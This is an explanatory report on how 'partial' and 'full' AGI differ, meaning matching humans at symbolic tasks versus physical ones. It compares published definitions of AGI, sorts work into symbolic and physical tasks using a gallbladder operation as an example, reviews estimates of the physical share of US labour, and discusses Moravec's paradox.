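# Partial and full AGI: whether AI will match humans at every symbolic task before it matches them in physical work

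## What do "partial" and "full" AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across a very wide range of tasks, unlike one that only plays chess or recognises faces. The term dates from the late 1990s, and several large companies now say AGI is their goal. Researchers disagree about which tasks should count. Some definitions include only what a person can do through a computer, such as writing, programming or giving legal advice. Others also include physical work, such as surgery, driving and housework. Machines have advanced much faster at computer work, so a system could meet the first kind of definition years before the second.

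People often ask whether AI will match humans at every task before it matches them in physical work. If "every task" is taken literally, the answer is no, because it includes physical tasks. People usually have a narrower question in mind, which is harder to answer: could a machine match humans at everything done through a screen while still being unable to change a tyre or make a bed?

In this report, partial AGI means AI that matches skilled humans at all symbolic tasks but not at physical ones. Full AGI means AI that, with suitable robot bodies, matches skilled humans at both kinds of task. Neither term is standard, and other writers use "full AGI" to mean something else.

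### Symbolic, physical and mixed tasks

A symbolic task, such as translating a contract, is one that a person or machine can do entirely by taking in and producing text, code, images or other data. A physical task, such as making a bed, requires a person or machine to move, change or handle a material object. A mixed task has steps of both kinds. In an operation, for example, the surgeon studies the scans, decides where to cut, and then cuts.

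Whether a task is symbolic or physical depends on the end result it requires, not on the form of the machine's output along the way. A robot's controller also turns data into data, taking in camera images and sending out motor commands, so if the form of the output decided the matter, physical tasks would count as symbolic too. But motor commands are only a step toward making a bed, while a file containing the translated contract is what a translation client ordered.

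Physical work that an AI system delegates to a person should not count as the system's own. Suppose a system finds a plumber, agrees a price by email and pays the invoice. It has done the symbolic task of arranging the repair, but the plumber has done the physical work. If the system got credit for that work, any software that could hire and pay people would count as physically competent.

Tasks that combine symbolic and physical work require full AGI. A partial AGI could read a patient's scans and plan an operation but not perform it. Electricians and nurses may spend much of the day reading, deciding and recording, but a purely symbolic system still could not do all of their work.

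A partial AGI must handle "all symbolic tasks", so a system that does most office work but fails at projects lasting several months does not qualify. Full AGI is judged on physical work "with suitable robot bodies", so software does not fail the test merely because nobody has connected it to an arm. The bodies do have to exist, however. If engineers cannot build a hand delicate enough to stitch a wound, nobody can show that software is able to stitch one, so full AGI depends on hardware as well as software.

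### How physical work dropped out of the definition

Early descriptions of human-level AI mixed symbolic and physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell jokes and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, did much the same in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it could do the jobs that people do for a living. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI, reports that Nilsson later required only the ability to automate the jobs,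 not that anyone actually automate them, partly because he expected many of the jobs to disappear anyway. The jobs in his lecture slides include computer programmer and financial examiner, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that could do only the desk jobs would fail. MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. Its example was the exam for a US commercial driver's licence, which has a written part and a driving part.

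The best-known physical test for AGI is the coffee test, which is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and brew coffee there, a remark MIRI traces to a 2007 piece in *PC World*. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a test. The robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do, find the coffee in the cupboard and make a cup.

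MIRI set out four such tests in what looked at the time like rising order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the "robot college student" test and the employment test. In the third, a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns a degree. Few people would now rank making coffee as easier for a machine than university coursework. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, rates current systems as expert at scientific questions with known answers and at coding tasks of several hours, but includes making a sandwich among the things they do worse than almost any human. This reversal is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

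The phrase "artificial general intelligence" itself began with a fairly broad scope. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind that reviews nine definitions, trace its first use to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He wanted systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise call for human intelligence, and factories and armies are not desk-bound places. (Other accounts give other dates. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* puts the coinage in the mid-20th century, and Todd credits Goertzel, around 2007. Gubrud's wording is on record and predates Goertzel's use, so 1997 has the better support. The mid-century date fits the ambition better than it fits the phrase.)

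Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, popularized the term with a narrower meaning. From 2001, they described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Scientific American an explanation for why this meaning won. She said researchers adopted the term because they thought their field had shrunk to single feats such as Deep Blue's chess, and they wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. As it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects, common definitions lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a similar sequence, but with a further narrowing to most of the *economically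 valuable* tasks a person could do at a computer.

Mitchell's account is plausible as a broad trend, but the dates do not line up as neatly as it suggests. Goertzel was using the cognitive wording a decade before he and his colleagues wrote down the coffee test. As late as 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, proposed five tasks for recognising AGI. They included understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Three years later he co-wrote a definition that deliberately leaves out motor skills. Physical work dropped out of the standard definition but remained part of the discussion.

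If Mitchell is right, the definition of AGI narrowed because robotics was hard, not because anyone had shown that handling objects requires no intelligence. This should make us a little suspicious of the narrower definition, since dropping whatever machines are bad at makes a definition easier to satisfy.

More recent work has mostly kept the scope limited to cognitive tasks, even where it disputes other points. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the DeepMind paper classes every system as either "narrow" or "general", and they proposed five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, describes the top level as a "fully general" system that can carry out the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, so a system could reach it without being able to handle physical objects.

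### Four definitions and what they leave out

The most quoted definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't exclude physical work, and people pay for a great deal of it. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include it, citing in a footnote the company's closure of its robotics division in 2021.

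That inference is now much weaker. Job postings described in The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* mention building "general-purpose robots" that could help progress towards AGI. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026), a laboratory that OpenAI opened in February 2025 had about 100 people collecting data within a year, and its staff were training a robotic arm to do household chores. Unnamed sources in the same report called the effort exploratory and not central to the company's mission, so it does not establish the opposite conclusion. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the AGI mission but offers no new definition.

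The word "most" in the charter also leaves open whether a partial AGI would qualify, because that depends on how much economically valuable work is symbolic. If more than half is, software alone could satisfy the charter. Otherwise, robots would have to do some of the work.

Morris and colleagues define a general system as one that performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They break this down into ten abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, and deliberately leave out motor skills and touch.

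*Physical AI*, an October 2026 monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is at the other end. It uses "Physical AGI" to mean an artificial system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans.

| Definition | What the system must do | Place of physical work | Would a partial AGI qualify? |
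|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No exclusion | Only if symbolic work is most of the total and the system does it better than people |
| Morris and colleagues | Match skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Adds generality, but is not a requirement | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | Motor skills and touch deliberately left out | Yes |
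| *Physical AI*, "Physical AGI" | Solve unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains | Required | No |

The two definitions that leave out physical work draw the line in slightly different places. Morris and colleagues sort tasks, and by "cognitive" they mean non-physical. Hendrycks and colleagues sort abilities, some of which physical tasks also require. Their list includes vision, hearing, reaction time, and how quickly and accurately the system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse, but it omits touch. In practice, their boundary matches what a computer can take in and send out more closely than any division between mind and body.

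"Physical AGI" is also not an exact synonym for full AGI. The Shanghai definition depends mostly on how a system copes with demands that nobody prepared it for, and a large but fixed repertoire is only weak evidence of that. Suppose a company engineered a separate robot program for every trade, each as good as a skilled worker. That collection might come close to full AGI on a list of tasks, but it would not be Physical AGI if the engineers had to go back to work for every new kind of job. A system may learn from people's demonstrations and corrections, provided they are counted among the resources used to adapt. The definition does not claim to cover all conceivable tasks, and generality is always relative to a stated scope, a standard of performance and a limit on resources. Stating these would help with the other definitions too, since two of the four rely on the words "most" and "wide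 range".

The choice of scope became a practical matter in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. The performance figures in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* all concern work on a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. Such results are relevant to a claim of partial AGI, but these scores are not high enough to establish it. They are nearly irrelevant to a claim of full AGI, because none of the tests involved a physical object.

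### Should physical work count?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill mainly because they want to measure the capabilities of the mind, not the quality of its actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) or sensors. A physicist who loses the use of her hands has not become less intelligent, and it would seem unfair to mark down a machine for having a poor gripper. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on how to score mental abilities, also proposes assessing physical skill separately, because a system could score 95 per cent on a cognitive battery and still lack motor control or the ability to find its way around a building.

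This argument excuses bad hardware, but it does not obviously excuse bad control. Much of manual skill is judging how hard to grip a cup and noticing when it begins to slip. The Shanghai paper makes the related point that recognising an object or describing a plausible plan is only the beginning, since the agent must also find out how the object is supported and what changes once contact is made. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, is a simple way to distinguish bad hardware from bad control. If a person can load a dishwasher by controlling a given robot, and the robot's own software cannot, then the actuators were good enough and something else was missing. The definition of full AGI therefore includes the clause "with suitable robot bodies", which sets aside the quality of the hardware but still requires the skill.

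Morris and colleagues rely less on a theory of mind. They note that most existing definitions already focus on cognitive tasks and that physical capabilities seem to lag behind. They concede that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, and deny only that AGI requires it. This threshold is coherent, but the concession largely supports those who think AGI should include physical work. By their own account, a system that lacks manual skill is less general than it could be, and less general than an ordinary person.

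One argument for the wider scope is the ordinary meaning of "general". A machine that can't clean a room or repair a roof falls well short of what people can do, and someone told that AI has matched humans "in general" will probably assume it can do both. Another argument is that the consequences depend on scope. Todd recommends using more precise milestones than AGI, and he lists AI that can do most economically important remote work separately from AI that can do most economically important tasks, including robotic manipulation. He associates human economic obsolescence only with the second milestone, so a government that prepared for obsolescence using a purely cognitive definition would be planning around the wrong milestone.

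Much of the disagreement over partial and full AGI is about the word, and it loses its importance once a speaker states which tasks the term covers. There is also a factual disagreement about whether general intelligence requires a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, and points out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and animals, all have one. Morris and colleagues also allow that machines may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. The hypothesis concerns how a mind can come about, which is a separate question from which tasks an AGI must perform. The example of humans and animals cannot rule out general intelligence without a body. But if the hypothesis were true, it would matter a good deal for the order of events, because progress towards partial AGI would depend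 on some of the same physical experience that full AGI requires.

### Legg's "minimal" and "full" AGI

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, uses "full AGI" in a way that could confuse readers. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he describes a scale that begins with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He would count a system as minimal AGI only if it passed all the typical cognitive tasks and teams of people with access to every detail of it then failed to find a weak point after months of searching.

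Legg distinguishes minimal from full AGI by whether a system can think as well as typical people or exceptional ones. Neither stage requires physical skill, so a system could meet his standard for full AGI by composing a symphony and still be unable to arrange chairs. Partial AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, because it must match skilled humans at every symbolic task, including composing.

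The difference matters most when someone quotes Legg's forecasts. He puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expects full AGI three to six years after it. That interval is his estimate of how long machines will take to progress from ordinary human thinking to the best human thinking. It doesn't cover how long robots will take to catch up.

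## Which human tasks are physical, and how much of all work are they?

Almost all jobs mix symbolic and physical tasks. For example, builders write estimates, and accountants sometimes fix printers. Working out how much work a partial AGI could do therefore means sorting tasks rather than occupations. Estimates of the share of paid US work that such a system could not do range from about a third to about two thirds, mostly because researchers define physical tasks differently and count different things.

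### Sorting tasks instead of occupations

Researchers usually start from O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, it briefly describes the tasks workers do. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 task-occupation pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

One such statement, "diagnose and repair heating systems", combines two tasks. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) used O\*NET's own finer list of work activities to split statements like this into 23,850 parts. They then had three language models grade each part on the thinking and physical skill it demands and the rules that restrict it. They treat the diagnosis as difficult but purely digital. The repair takes less thought, but somebody has to do it by hand in unpredictable surroundings.

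Their physical scale has five grades:

- Grade 0: the work happens entirely on a computer.
- Grade 1: the worker has to perceive a place or move through it, but not touch particular objects.
- Grade 2: the worker handles objects in a workspace that someone could fully engineer, such as a factory station.
- Grade 3: the surroundings are unpredictable, but the worker could stop for five seconds without harm.
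- Grade 4: a five-second pause would cause failure.

The heating example is slightly oversimplified, because somebody has to open the boiler and hold a meter to it before there are any readings to reason about. This is a general problem with sorting tasks by their written descriptions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* also notes that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access.

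Manual trades also include symbolic tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for O\*NET tasks involving enough text for a language model to save a worker at least 10 per cent of the time the task takes, and asked experienced workers to rate the models' attempts. Workers accepted the output without edits most often in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 per cent. The study excluded purely physical activities, so that figure covers only the paperwork and planning in those jobs. Office jobs also include some physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga grade 90 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations as within AI's cognitive reach, but 6 percentage points of that 90 are tasks that also require something physical.

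Averages for whole occupations hide this mixture, most of all in medicine. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to what robots might one day do, then compared the scores with an older index of exposure to language models. The two measures rank 22 job families in almost opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.93), with construction the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models. Healthcare practitioners scored close to average on both. These scores only rank occupations, so finding what share of a surgeon's work is physical requires looking at an operation.

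### A gallbladder removal, step by step

In the usual keyhole operation, the surgeon makes a few small cuts in the abdomen, inserts a camera and long thin instruments, and works from the picture on a screen. The gallbladder has its own artery and drains through a short tube called the cystic duct. The surgeon has to close and cut both without damaging the nearby main bile duct.

| Step | What it involves | Kind |
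|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asking about symptoms and reading blood tests and scans, but also pressing on the abdomen and holding the ultrasound probe | Both |
| Consent | Explaining the risks and alternatives, answering questions, recording the patient's decision | Symbolic |
| Planning | Deciding whether and when to operate, and by which method | Symbolic |
| Reading the anatomy | Recognising the duct and artery on the screen, while pulling tissue aside to expose them | Both |
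| Cutting and clipping | Closing and dividing the duct and artery, freeing the gallbladder from the liver, taking it out | Physical |
| Reacting to bleeding | Finding the source, choosing a response and stopping the flow | Both |
| Notes | Recording what happened and what care the patient needs next | Symbolic |

A partial AGI could do the consent, the planning and the notes, and could help with the thinking in three other steps, but it could not remove the gallbladder. One missing step can stop the whole job, so counting the steps a system can do is a poor way to judge whether it can do the job.

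Obtaining consent is a symbolic task because the conversation consists of words. A hospital or a court may insist that a human do it, but that is a rule about who may do the task. Cutting and clipping take a great deal of judgement, but they are physical tasks because they are finished only when the tissue has changed.

Some of the steps marked "both" are easier to split into cognitive and physical parts than others. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that they can all be split, and treats every task in his model of economic growth as either cognitive or physical. That is a fair simplification for diagnosis, since a technician can hold the probe while a system somewhere else reads the image. It works less well for reading the anatomy during surgery, because what the surgeon sees depends on what she does with her hands. She pulls on the gallbladder, sees what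 moves, and uses that to decide where to clear away a little more tissue before looking again. A system that only watched the video could name the structures in view, but it could not uncover those still hidden.

Bleeding links the two even more closely. By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's five-second test, most of the careful dissection would probably be grade 3, because the surgeon can stop and think, but dealing with heavy bleeding would be grade 4.

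### Three tests for a physical task

One way to tell whether a task is physical is to ask whether a remote worker could do it. *Consequences of automating remote work*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, uses this test and defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The test is easy to apply and matches the partial AGI idea fairly well, but it misclassifies some tasks. A surgeon who removes a gallbladder by controlling a robot from another city looks like a remote worker because she works through a screen and a network connection, even though she cuts into a patient. The test can also exclude symbolic work. An intelligence analyst may do nothing but read and write, yet be unable to work from home because she is allowed to read secret files only inside a guarded building.

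**Does it need a body on site?** This test correctly counts the distant surgeon's work as physical, because the robot's instruments are a body in the operating theatre. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a similar test, setting aside any task that irreducibly requires a physical body, whether for manual labour, fine dexterity or moving around. The test wrongly counts some tasks as physical when custom or law requires a person to be present. An exam invigilator has to sit in the hall, but her job is to watch and to report cheating, which software with a few cameras could in principle do.

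One way to classify a task is to ask whether a machine could get it done just by giving spoken instructions to an unskilled person. If it could, the person lacked only knowledge, and the task counts as symbolic. This test detects trained manual skill but misses the ordinary kind, which housework mostly depends on. It works well for surgery, which it classes as physical because nobody could talk a passer-by through clipping a cystic duct. But it is badly wrong about mopping, which it classes as symbolic because a passer-by can mop a floor with hardly any instruction. The passer-by supplies grip, balance and eyesight, which almost every adult has and a robot would need. The test also credits the machine with work that the person did.

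Judging a task by its end result avoids these mistakes. The surgeon operating remotely and the person mopping both change something material, while the analyst and the invigilator produce only information. Some tasks are harder to classify because they produce information that someone has to physically go and get, as when a surveyor climbs onto a roof to write a report. These are best treated as mixed tasks, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put them in a separate category, grade 1.

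Teleoperation complicates the remote-worker test, but it also helps show whether a robot fails at a physical task because of its hardware or its control. Surgeons already remove gallbladders through robots that they control from a console, so if the same robot can't do the operation by itself, the problem is its control.

Success at teleoperation is better evidence of what a robot's hardware can do than failure is, because an operator may fail with a capable arm if the picture arrives late or she can't feel what the gripper is touching. Even a robot that succeeds may be too slow. If a person needs an hour to fold a basket of laundry through a robot and ten minutes by hand, the robot can do the task but does not yet match a skilled human, and better software may not make it fast enough. Each result also applies only to the robot and task tested, so a robot that can clip a duct may still be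 unable to lift the patient off the table.

### How much paid work is physical?

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman produced the best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home during the 2020 pandemic. According to Epoch AI, they classified nearly 1,000 occupations using workers' answers to O\*NET surveys. Signs that a job could not be done from home included using email less than once a month, working outdoors every day and dealing with violent people every week. They concluded that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages.

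The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) gives two more measures of the same kind. By February 2020, 42 per cent of workers were in occupations that did not require physical presence, and almost 50 per cent were in occupations with heavy use of email, phone and memos.

*Agents, robots, and us*, a report from McKinsey's research institute (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, November 2025), classifies 65 per cent of US work hours as nonphysical and 35 per cent as physical.

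| Estimate | What it counts | How the researchers sorted the work | Symbolic or remote | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman, 2020 | Jobs | Survey answers about working conditions | 37% | 63% |
| Dingel and Neiman, 2020 | Wages | The same | 46% | 54% |
| Federal Reserve, for February 2020 | Workers | Occupations that do not require physical presence | 42% | 58% |
| Epoch AI, undated | O\*NET tasks | GPT-4o judged whether a person could do each task remotely | 34% | 66% |
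| Yee and colleagues, 2025 | Hours | Capabilities that each activity requires | 65% | 35% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026 | O\*NET tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each task needs a body | 56.1% | 43.9% |

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find that 40.2 per cent of US labour time goes to tasks that are purely digital, within current AI's cognitive abilities and free of professional or legal barriers. This figure excludes digital tasks that fail either of the other two conditions, so the digital share of labour time is at least 40.2 per cent and the physical share is at most about 60 per cent. That is consistent with McKinsey's figure but is only weak evidence for it.

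Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether they count face-to-face work along with work that needs a body. Epoch AI and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink both used a language model to label individual O\*NET tasks. Epoch AI classed 66 per cent as impossible to do remotely, while Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink classed only 43.9 per cent as requiring a body. Some of the gap must come from using different models and instructions. The rest is probably work such as teaching a class or calming an angry customer at a counter, where a person is present but doesn't have to move anything. A partial AGI might do that work through a screen, though the pupils and customers might not like it.

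The share also depends on whether one counts tasks or occupations. Epoch AI found that 34 per cent of tasks were remote, but that only 13 per cent of occupations had five remote tasks as their five most important, since a single physical task among the five rules an occupation out. That makes Dingel and Neiman's finding that 37 per cent of jobs were fully remote harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic lowered the standard for remote work, since people accepted video appointments with doctors that they would previously have thought inadequate. Symbolic work also looks larger when measured by pay than by number of workers. If 37 per cent of jobs earn 46 per cent of pay, the average job that can be done from home pays about 45 per cent more than the average job that can't.

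Counting tasks gives a task that takes five minutes a week the same weight as one that fills the day, and an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions. Counting hours avoids this and is closer to what people usually mean by "how much work", but researchers still have to decide how to classify mixed activities. Yee and colleagues classify activities that need both physical and cognitive capabilities as physical. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink classify a task as digital if a worker can do it *primarily* by digital means, so some mixed tasks count as digital.

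Measures based on working habits can also change while the work stays much the same. In the Federal Reserve's data, the share of employment in occupations with heavy use of email, phone and memos rose from under 10 per cent in 2003 to almost 50 per cent in early 2020. The share in occupations that don't require physical presence rose only from 35 to 42 per cent over the same period. The larger increase reflects office workers sending more email and isn't evidence that physical work had disappeared.

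The most useful figures for distinguishing partial from full AGI are 35 per cent of hours and 43.9 per cent of tasks, because both are based on the work itself rather than where people do it. Both are uncertain, since McKinsey's 35 per cent depends on its own classification and the 43.9 per cent depends on a language model's reading of one-line task descriptions. Two other models agreed with that model's yes-or-no judgement on about 94 to 95 per cent of tasks, but all three could share the same blind spots. A reasonable guess is that somewhat over a third of paid US work is physical or mixed, and that the share is higher in poorer countries, where more people farm.

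Whether software alone could satisfy OpenAI's charter depends on the estimate. Symbolic work accounts for a clear majority of working hours in McKinsey's estimate, but just under half of wages in Dingel and Neiman's.

Another McKinsey estimate, from Yee and colleagues, is that existing technology could in theory automate 57 per cent of US work hours, with software agents covering 44 points and robots 13. That is about two thirds of nonphysical hours and a little over a third of physical ones. The estimate includes technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and "robots" here means any machine that automates physical work. It is the more cautious of two scenarios, and the other puts the total at 65 per cent. People sometimes misread the 44 and 13 per cent as the sizes of the nonphysical and physical parts of work, but the 13 per cent is only the share that machines could already automate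 in theory, and the physical part is nearly three times as large.

Physical work is also concentrated in certain jobs. About 40 per cent of US workers, including drivers, cooks, construction workers and healthcare aides, spend more than half their working time on physical tasks.

### Unpaid work

All these estimates leave out unpaid work. O\*NET describes occupations, so it covers hotel cleaners and restaurant cooks but not people who clean and cook in their own homes. Even if that work were added, a count by wages would value it at zero.

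Including unpaid work would probably raise the physical share. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that every task of paid dishwashers, maids and housekeeping cleaners requires a body, and washing up at home is probably no different. But some unpaid work isn't physical. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the example of planning a child's summer. A parent has to find out what the child likes, check which camps have places, and fit everything around the schedules of friends, relatives and other carers. This involves hundreds of constraints, but a parent could do all of it by phone and email.

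The effect of counting unpaid work depends on *r*, the hours of unpaid work for each hour of paid work, and *u*, the physical share of those unpaid hours. If the physical share of paid work is McKinsey's 35 per cent, the physical share of all work is (0.35 + *r* × *u*) / (1 + *r*). If people did half an hour of unpaid work for every paid hour, more than 80 per cent of the unpaid work would have to be physical for physical work to be the majority overall. If unpaid and paid hours were equal, the unpaid share would have to be more than 65 per cent. Both thresholds seem plausible, since unpaid work includes cooking, cleaning and laundry.

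Time-use surveys, in which people record what they did over a day, can supply *r*. The physical share is harder to estimate from them, because a diary entry such as "childcare" covers both reading a story aloud and changing a nappy. Some care is also not clearly physical or symbolic. A parent watching a toddler near a pond may sit still for an hour, but she is useful only because she could reach the child in time.

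## Why have machines advanced faster with symbols than with objects?

Researchers explain the slow progress of machines at physical work in two main ways. The first is that evolution has made us so good at seeing and moving that we fail to notice how hard these things are. The second is that engineers working on physical tasks have little training data, slow feedback, unreliable simulations and fragile hardware. Both can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which skills machines will learn first, and so far the engineering explanation's predictions have been more accurate.

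### Moravec's argument from evolution

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. For a chess-playing robot, picking up the pieces is harder than choosing moves that beat a grandmaster.

His explanation has five steps:

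1. Animals have sensed and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving the parts of the brain that do it.
2. Those parts work without conscious effort, so people don't notice how much they do.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, and people find it slow and tiring.
4. People judge a task by the effort it costs them, so they rate chess as harder than walking.
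5. An engineer has to build both abilities from nothing, and finds that walking requires far more machinery.

Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because older knowledge supports it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, concluding that humans are specialists in surviving, not general thinkers. They consider even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer plays much better.

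Age alone does not explain the pattern. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, points out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communicating well, however, brings little advantage in a species whose other members communicate badly, so there was little selection for it until human culture took off.

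Erdil also argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have stored a billion years of experience in the brain. By his estimate the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much as the genome holds. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general design, some basic instincts and the way it learns, not its individual connections, so each person has to learn to see and move within a lifetime. This is encouraging for roboticists because it means a well-designed learner can acquire physical skill in a few years from the experience of a single body.

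On this account, current machines lack the right way of learning. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in that time. The largest AI systems already use at least that much computation and much more data. If people still see and handle things better, their brains must have better algorithms for those skills.

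Erdil argues that we misjudge how hard tasks are because we go by how much people differ at them. Almost everyone walks well, so walking looks easy, while the best mathematicians are many times better than typical ones, so mathematics looks hard. He suggests a rough signal for when machines should take over a task: the further the best people are ahead of the median after equal training, the earlier it should happen. In the comments on a repost of his essay, one reader objected that gymnasts and basketball professionals are also far better than the rest of us. Another replied that the claim concerns old skills such as walking and running. The fastest marathon takes about two hours and a typical 30-year-old could walk one in nine, but a typical person given a similar multiple of a chess champion's thinking time still couldn't win. This defends the claim for walking but not for surgery, a recent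 skill that some people perform much better than others. Erdil still expects surgeons to be among the last to lose work to machines, because of the dexterity involved, although his signal would suggest that they lose it earlier.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Moravec's paradox holds that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Nobody has tested this properly, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and compare the ratings. Narayanan argues that AI researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, which are easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse, and leave out tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

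| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, every day without anyone remarking on it. Few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting the stock market. If one leaves out both groups, only tasks where people and machines differ remain, so what is hard for one looks easy for the other. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reaches the milder conclusion that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned.

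Narayanan also doubts that the paradox helps with forecasting. Researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of it, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers had not yet used graphics chips to run them. Narayanan does not accept that reasoning is easy for machines either. The programs Moravec praised, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked out how to stack blocks in a tiny world with fixed rules, but failed when people applied them to messier problems.

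The forecasting record is somewhat better than this suggests. In December 2024, Erdil used the paradox to predict that machines would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, digital art and parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Nearly two years later, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) listed programming, mathematics and cybersecurity as the fields where AI had advanced most.

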